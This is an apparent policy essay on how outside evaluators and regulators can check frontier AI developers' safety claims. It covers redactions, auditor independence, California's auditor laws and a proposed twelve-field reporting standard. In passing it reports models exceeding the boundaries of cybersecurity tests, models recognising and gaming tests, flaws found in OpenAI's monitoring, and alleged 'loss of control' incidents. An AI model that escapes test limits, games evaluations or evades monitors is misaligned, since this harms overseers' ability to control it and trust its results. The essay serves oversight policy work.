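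Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it didn't want confidential information to help other developers. In its report on the investigation, METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

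For that investigation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The redaction terms it announced in October are narrower, so METR's first reports under them will show how much more the public gets to see.

Some agreements allow less. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose redactions independently. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo uses "attestation" in a different sense, to mean OpenAI's own confirmation of what an employee has said. Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

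### Who the evaluators are

An attestation's reliability depends on the body that signs it, and evaluators have often disclosed little about themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. It gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine subjects, regardless of the quality of the evaluation.

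The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had assessed, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 scored zero on access. The reports averaged 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the company chose the evaluators and who paid them. All seven reports by METR, Apollo and Britain's AISI scored zero on integrity. Twelve reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

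These omissions affect how much weight a result deserves. If an evaluator found no dangerous ability, readers need to know whether it had a month with a model without safeguards or a day with the public version. They also need to know whether it hoped for more work from the developer. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that would report these facts and explain the choices behind them. Some newer reports already disclose more. SecureBio gave the dates of its access, the state of the filters and its scientists' combined 36 years of laboratory experience.

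### California's auditor laws

California has begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which a legal briefing on Mondaq calls the first laws of their kind in the United States.

AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. They may not audit their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An audit report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, and whether the client followed its own safety standards. Mondaq's list of required contents doesn't include how the client chose the auditor or how much it paid, which Staufer and colleagues found were the facts reported least.

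The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. It would probably cover a compliance audit under SB 53, but it might not cover a test of a model's knowledge, such as SecureBio's.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations". Those that hold it must report each year on their methods and on funding that could affect their independence. Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts will have to decide how much weight an audit carries. If they gave much weight to any audit, whatever its scope, companies would have a reason to buy the narrowest one available.

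Newsom's order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for the credential by 1 May 2027 and open its register of auditors that year. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December for the register. The order also asked for advice on placing credentialed organisations inside frontier companies to verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. That would bring the state much closer to checking the documents SB 53 requires companies to publish.

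The state can also seek evidence through a lawsuit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over records it could withhold from a voluntary evaluator.

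### Payment, expertise and security

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. METR avoids this by refusing compensation for its evaluations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so at least one evaluator can grow without charging the companies it assesses. But METR accepts free access and tokens from developers, and a company that disliked its findings could offer less of either next time. To prevent that, evaluators need a right to access as well as outside funding.

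Other ties to a developer can matter as much as a fee. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

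The shortage of experts is harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Using AI to read the documents is only a partial solution. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

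Krell is right if the aim is to vouch for a whole company. But small teams can still do well on a narrow question, since two people found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in only three weeks. A regulator with few experts could therefore have the claims that matter most to a safety decision checked first.

Outside access also creates security risks. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Irregular's misunderstanding with Anthropic had similar results. These cases are a good reason for strict controls, but developers have had such failures in their own tests too, so excluding outsiders would not remove the danger.

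Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. OpenAI's summer pilot reduced that risk by keeping its devices on the premises. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion also include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring someone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Being watched could make staff less willing to speak freely to evaluators. Restricting evaluators to one company at a time would use up scarce experts faster and make it harder for any one person to compare how two developers test their models.

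## What a minimum standard would specify

Outside evaluators can check a claim only if it is specific enough to be shown false. Several groups have proposed what developers should have to disclose, and together their proposals cover most of what a minimum standard would need.

### What the proposals would make developers write

The proposals differ most in how much detail they require. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) would require a large developer to publish its safety framework and a system card for each new model. The card would "summarize" the developer's tests, results and safeguards, so the four sentences that might satisfy SB 53 might also satisfy this proposal. The developer would also certify that it had followed its framework, briefly justify each redaction, and have 30 days to correct a violation. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in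 Frontier AI* (2025) defended such light rules by arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

Eleven months later, Anthropic (2026) asked for far more in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The report would include any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted text and publish a review. Readers of the public version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. Anthropic would have to change little to meet the timetable, since its own policy already commits it to a report every three to six months, but some competitors would have to start from nothing.

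In its 2025 comments to a Californian working group, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, had asked for still more detail about tests, with enough scientific information for independent experts to repeat them. It considered labels such as "low" or "medium" risk to be of limited value on their own.

Published results rarely include enough detail for a reader to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published scores and traces each one to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. The system covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of its entries lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement,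 their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. The 96.5% figure may exaggerate the problem, because a setting that a developer published elsewhere could count as missing if nobody had copied it into the database.

Reuel and colleagues made every field optional because long forms discourage evaluators. This is sensible for a public database, but a regulator that did the same would let developers keep omitting what they omit now.

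The proposals also differ on who should see the answers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending details of training methods, computing power and upcoming models only to governments. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that file reports. This scheme might have brought OpenAI's early warnings to Anthropic, but it would not guarantee the public access to any of the information.

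Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, wrote its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) for investors and other readers of company-wide reports. A company would explain how its board oversees AI, which executive is accountable and what events require the board's attention. It would leave out anything not material to readers' decisions, since unnecessary detail can hide what matters. These recommendations would help an official find out who is responsible for a decision, but they offer little guidance on reporting a test of a particular model.

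In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the AI Office list the judgements developers must make that science can't settle, and that each developer explain what it chose and why. For instance, when OpenAI tested Astra's abilities, it counted refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate the model than miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI disclosed this, but readers could easily take it for a technical detail. The AI Office would not tell companies which choices to make, but it could see which companies regularly chose differently from the rest.

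None of these proposals prescribes a particular test. For a regulator, their most important disagreement is over who decides what to include. If companies can omit whatever they consider immaterial, a missing answer may mean that a fact was unimportant, unknown or embarrassing. With a fixed list, a developer that hasn't run a test has to write "not tested", and the regulator can ask why.

### Internal use and changes after release

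Two narrower proposals cover what happens outside a model's launch. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list 15 questions about the models that companies use for their own research and operations. They give priority to four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
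- Which safeguards apply to them?
- What share of the changes to the company's training software does a human expert review, and how?

After release, the largest gap is in information about harm. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a Partnership on AI review of 13 model providers. The review found that more is known than ever about how people use models, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system card that developers keep up to date, with an identifying number for each safety fault they fix. Security researchers already number software flaws this way. If Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap had such a number, the company could attach it to every earlier report that relied on the classifier.

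### The twelve fields

The table combines these proposals with STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A developer would complete the table for each test that its safety conclusion depends on, and list its other dangerous-capability tests with their scores so that it couldn't report only reassuring results. "Synthesis" marks a requirement that none of the proposals contains in that form.

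| Field | What the developer writes | Who sees it | When it is due | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version tested, and how it differs from the one released | Public | At release | STREAM |
| Threat model | Who might cause the harm, by what route, and which abilities would help | Public outline; dangerous details regulator-only | At release | STREAM; Anthropic (2026) |
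| Test and sample size | What the test measures, the number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, and a sample question | Public; dangerous samples attested | At release | STREAM |
| Conditions | Safeguards, harness, tools, attempts, budget, cheating, and signs that the model recognised the test | Public | At release | STREAM in part; cheating and recognition are synthesis |
| Result with uncertainty | The score, its 95% interval and the number of runs | Public | At release | STREAM |
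| Comparison point | Scores of a described group of people, and of an older model under the same conditions | Public | People at release; older model within 30 days | STREAM for people; older model is synthesis |
| Threshold fixed in advance | The score that would change the conclusion, and how the interval counts | Regulator-only at first, then public | Before the final tests, then at release | Synthesis |
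| Conclusion and dissent | The verdict, what would reverse it, disputed choices, disagreements, and who decided | Public, without dissenters' names | At release | STREAM; Martino Lena |
| Safeguards and their tests | Which protections cover which users, who attacked them, for how long, and with what success | Public summary; working attacks regulator-only | Summary at release; full results within 30 days | Kolt and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues; attack figures are synthesis |
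| Internal use | The models' abilities, access and independence, and how people check their work | Public summary; details regulator-only | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Charnock and colleagues |
| Changes since release | A dated log of changes to the model and its safeguards, and of faults | Public; unfixed faults regulator-only | Within 30 days, or beforehand if a change weakens a safeguard | Sidhpurwala and colleagues; deadlines are synthesis |
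| Withheld items | Each omission, the reason, and when the reason will lapse | Public list; contents attested | With every filing | Anthropic (2025); the end date is synthesis |

A developer should file its numerical risk threshold with a regulator before the final tests. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies that follow the European code must already decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. But readers of a published report can't tell whether the company chose a number before or after it saw the result. The filing would prove that the company chose the number before the final tests. The developer may have tested earlier versions of the model by then, so it should also file any scores it already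 has.

Most of the table is public because most of these facts are harmless. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that transparency should apply mainly to how people build and check a test, and not necessarily to questions still in use. It would also require the date of the test's last substantial update and its saturation status, so that readers can tell if the test has become too easy.

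### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a developer published this about an invented model:

> We evaluated Model K extensively for cyber risk with leading experts. It does not give attackers meaningful help, and we have robust safeguards in place. We consider the overall risk low.

No test result could contradict this statement, because the developer doesn't explain what "meaningful" or "low" means. A version that met the standard might read as follows (all numbers are invented).

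> We are releasing Model K, version 2.1. We tested a copy that lacked refusal training but was otherwise identical. Our main concern is that a criminal group with basic programming skills could use the model to break into company networks. The test has 200 tasks, each requiring the model to exploit a known flaw in a copy of real business software. We switched off our filters, gave the model standard hacking tools, and allowed it ten attempts per task and two million tokens per attempt. One success in ten counted as a pass. The model mentioned being tested in 4% of attempts and did about equally well in the others. It passed 54 tasks, or 27%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 33%. Our previous model passed 19% under the same conditions. Twelve professional security testers, who each had ten of the tasks and a day for each one, averaged 41%. Before the test, we told the regulator that we would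 treat the model as dangerous unless the whole interval was below 35%. The interval was below that limit, so we did not treat the model as dangerous. In six other tasks, the model found the answer in a file we had left on the test machine, and we counted these as failures. Counting them as passes would have raised the score to 30% and the top of the interval to 36%, which is above the limit. Two of our seven reviewers thought we should have counted them as passes. Our head of safety made the final decision. An outside team attacked our filters for 300 hours and found two methods that worked on more than half of 50 forbidden requests. We have blocked both, and the team has confirmed this. About 900 employees use Model K, which can work for six hours before a person checks it. People review 70% of the changes it makes to our training software. We are withholding the test's tasks for as long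 as we use them, because future models could learn the answers. An independent laboratory has examined the tasks and published a statement. We will log any changes to the model on this page.

An official can now see that the conclusion depends on six tasks, and could ask the developer to delete the stray file and run those tasks again. If the model then passed four or more, the top of the interval would rise above 35%, and the company's own rule would require it to treat the model as dangerous. An official who had read only the first version would not have known to ask for this.

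The official might still doubt that 35% is the right limit, or that the tasks resemble an attack on a network that people are defending. Both are specific objections that the developer can answer. The new version also fits on about a page.

### Whether developers would just fill in the form

A developer could complete all twelve fields and still give officials the wrong impression. CDT uses the term "transparency-washing" for token disclosures that create no real accountability, and warns that weak rules use up political will and regulators' time. Tech Policy Press's *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that traditional risk assessment can't adequately account for how these models behave, and so may give regulators false confidence.

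Developers would find it harder to give empty answers if each field required a number, a date or a sample question. But any fixed list will miss something, so a regulator would also need a general rule that developers must add any other fact that could change a reader's view of the risk. This is Partnership on AI's materiality principle, used only to add facts to the form and never to remove them. An evaluator who had seen both the full and public versions of a report could apply Anthropic's 2026 criterion and say publicly whether the public version supports the same conclusion.

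Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report could also lead developers to avoid rigorous tests, because they would have to disclose the results. CDT expects the opposite, because companies would be reluctant to skip an important test if they had to admit it publicly. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what happens when a developer skips a test. A developer that skips a test has nothing to disclose if the law requires only results, but it gains less from skipping if it must also publicly write "not tested." A regulator could further discourage skipping tests by treating an untested model as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise.

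### The cost to smaller developers

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of the work to come in the first report, when a company has to inventory its internal models and set up a process. After that, it can reuse material from its model cards and its confidential filings to the states. The most expensive items in the table are likely to be human comparisons and long attacks on safeguards. The standard would require a company only to disclose whether it did this work. A small developer could write "no human comparison", and officials would know that its evidence was thin.

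Rules usually protect small companies by exempting them. In 2025, Anthropic suggested, as examples, cut-offs of around $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Its 2026 proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $300 million in AI revenue and $600 million in AI research spending would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on models' abilities may eventually make more sense, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

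Until then, a regulator could ask smaller frontier developers only for the model and version, the results of any dangerous-capability tests they have run, their conclusion and their safeguards. A government institute could test the most capable of these models itself. This would move some of the cost to taxpayers but give officials results they could compare directly.

### Rules that outlast the science

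The twelve fields apply to any test, so Anthropic's argument that test methods soon go out of date is a weak objection to them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a flexible law that delegates technical decisions, including those on thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats.

Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a way NIST has suggested to organise such rules. A universal template defines the shared fields, and separate "profiles" explain how they apply in each area. NIST had industries such as finance and healthcare in mind, but profiles could also cover types of risk. For a virology quiz, a biology profile would define sample size as the number of questions. If specialists rated the model's help instead, as they did for Anthropic in September 2026, the developer would report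 how many took part, what they knew and how each rated it.

A regulator could revise the profiles every year without returning to the legislature, but an agency with too few experts might let the largest developers write them. Partnership on AI recommends testing drafts with organisations outside the technology industry and publishing example answers, which would also help officials who aren't engineers.

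### Reports at release or on a fixed schedule

Most of the table's fields are due when a model comes out, and launches are already rushed. If a company can't release a model until its report is finished, staff will be under pressure to finish quickly, and safety researchers may spend the last weeks before launch writing instead of testing. A report at release also comes too late to cover internal use, because employees may have been using the model for months. CDT adds that developers now often release small updates that may not seem to deserve their own system cards but can together change a model considerably.

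A fixed schedule avoids these problems. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. These reports would cover models the company never releases, and they could be short if little had changed. Officials could also plan their work around known dates and compare companies at the same point in time.

If reports were only quarterly, a company could release a model the day after filing one, and officials would then wait three months for the evidence. In 2026, OpenAI released Astra just 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, so the whole episode might have fallen between two quarterly reports. An official who relies on the last report is judging a newer model by tests of an older one. This is reasonable only if the company's safeguards are strong enough for any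 model it is likely to build in the next few months, which becomes harder to ensure as progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2026 proposal allows for this by stating that its six-monthly reports may need to become more frequent.

The best arrangement therefore combines the two. At release, the developer would publish the evidence it used to make its decision, which it must already have. It would get another 30 days for slower work, such as retesting an older model, and would report on internal use every 90 days. The hardest term to define is "significant change". Charnock and colleagues discuss requiring a new report whenever something undermines the safety argument in the last one. A developer might miss such a change or prefer not to admit it, so the 90-day deadline would still be necessary.

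### What the regulator needs

Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs four things before it receives these reports: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. Security matters because a file of several companies' unfixed weaknesses would be a valuable target. They suggest sending biological details to a biosecurity agency and cyber details to a cybersecurity agency, so no single office has to hold everything.

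The number of filings would be manageable. If eight developers each released four models a year and filed four quarterly reports, the regulator would receive 64 filings a year. If two specialists spent a week on each, the work would take 128 person-weeks, or about three full-time jobs. In practice, the office would need more people, because few specialists know all four relevant fields (biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and statistics), and someone would also have to check the answers.

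A regulator's staff can do little with the filings unless they can get answers to follow-up questions. At a minimum, the regulator would need powers to see withheld text, demand the records behind an answer and have someone repeat a test. The European Commission already has similar powers. A regulator could repeat one randomly chosen test per developer each year, so that companies would not know in advance which result it would check.

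There is less agreement about the power to stop a model. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would let an agency seek fines or restrictions if a required report is missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or not independent, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, one option in the proposal would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. But the agency could then do nothing about a danger that its staff spotted in a filing if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it. A compromise would let the agency order another test on its own judgement but require it to get a court's approval before restricting the model.
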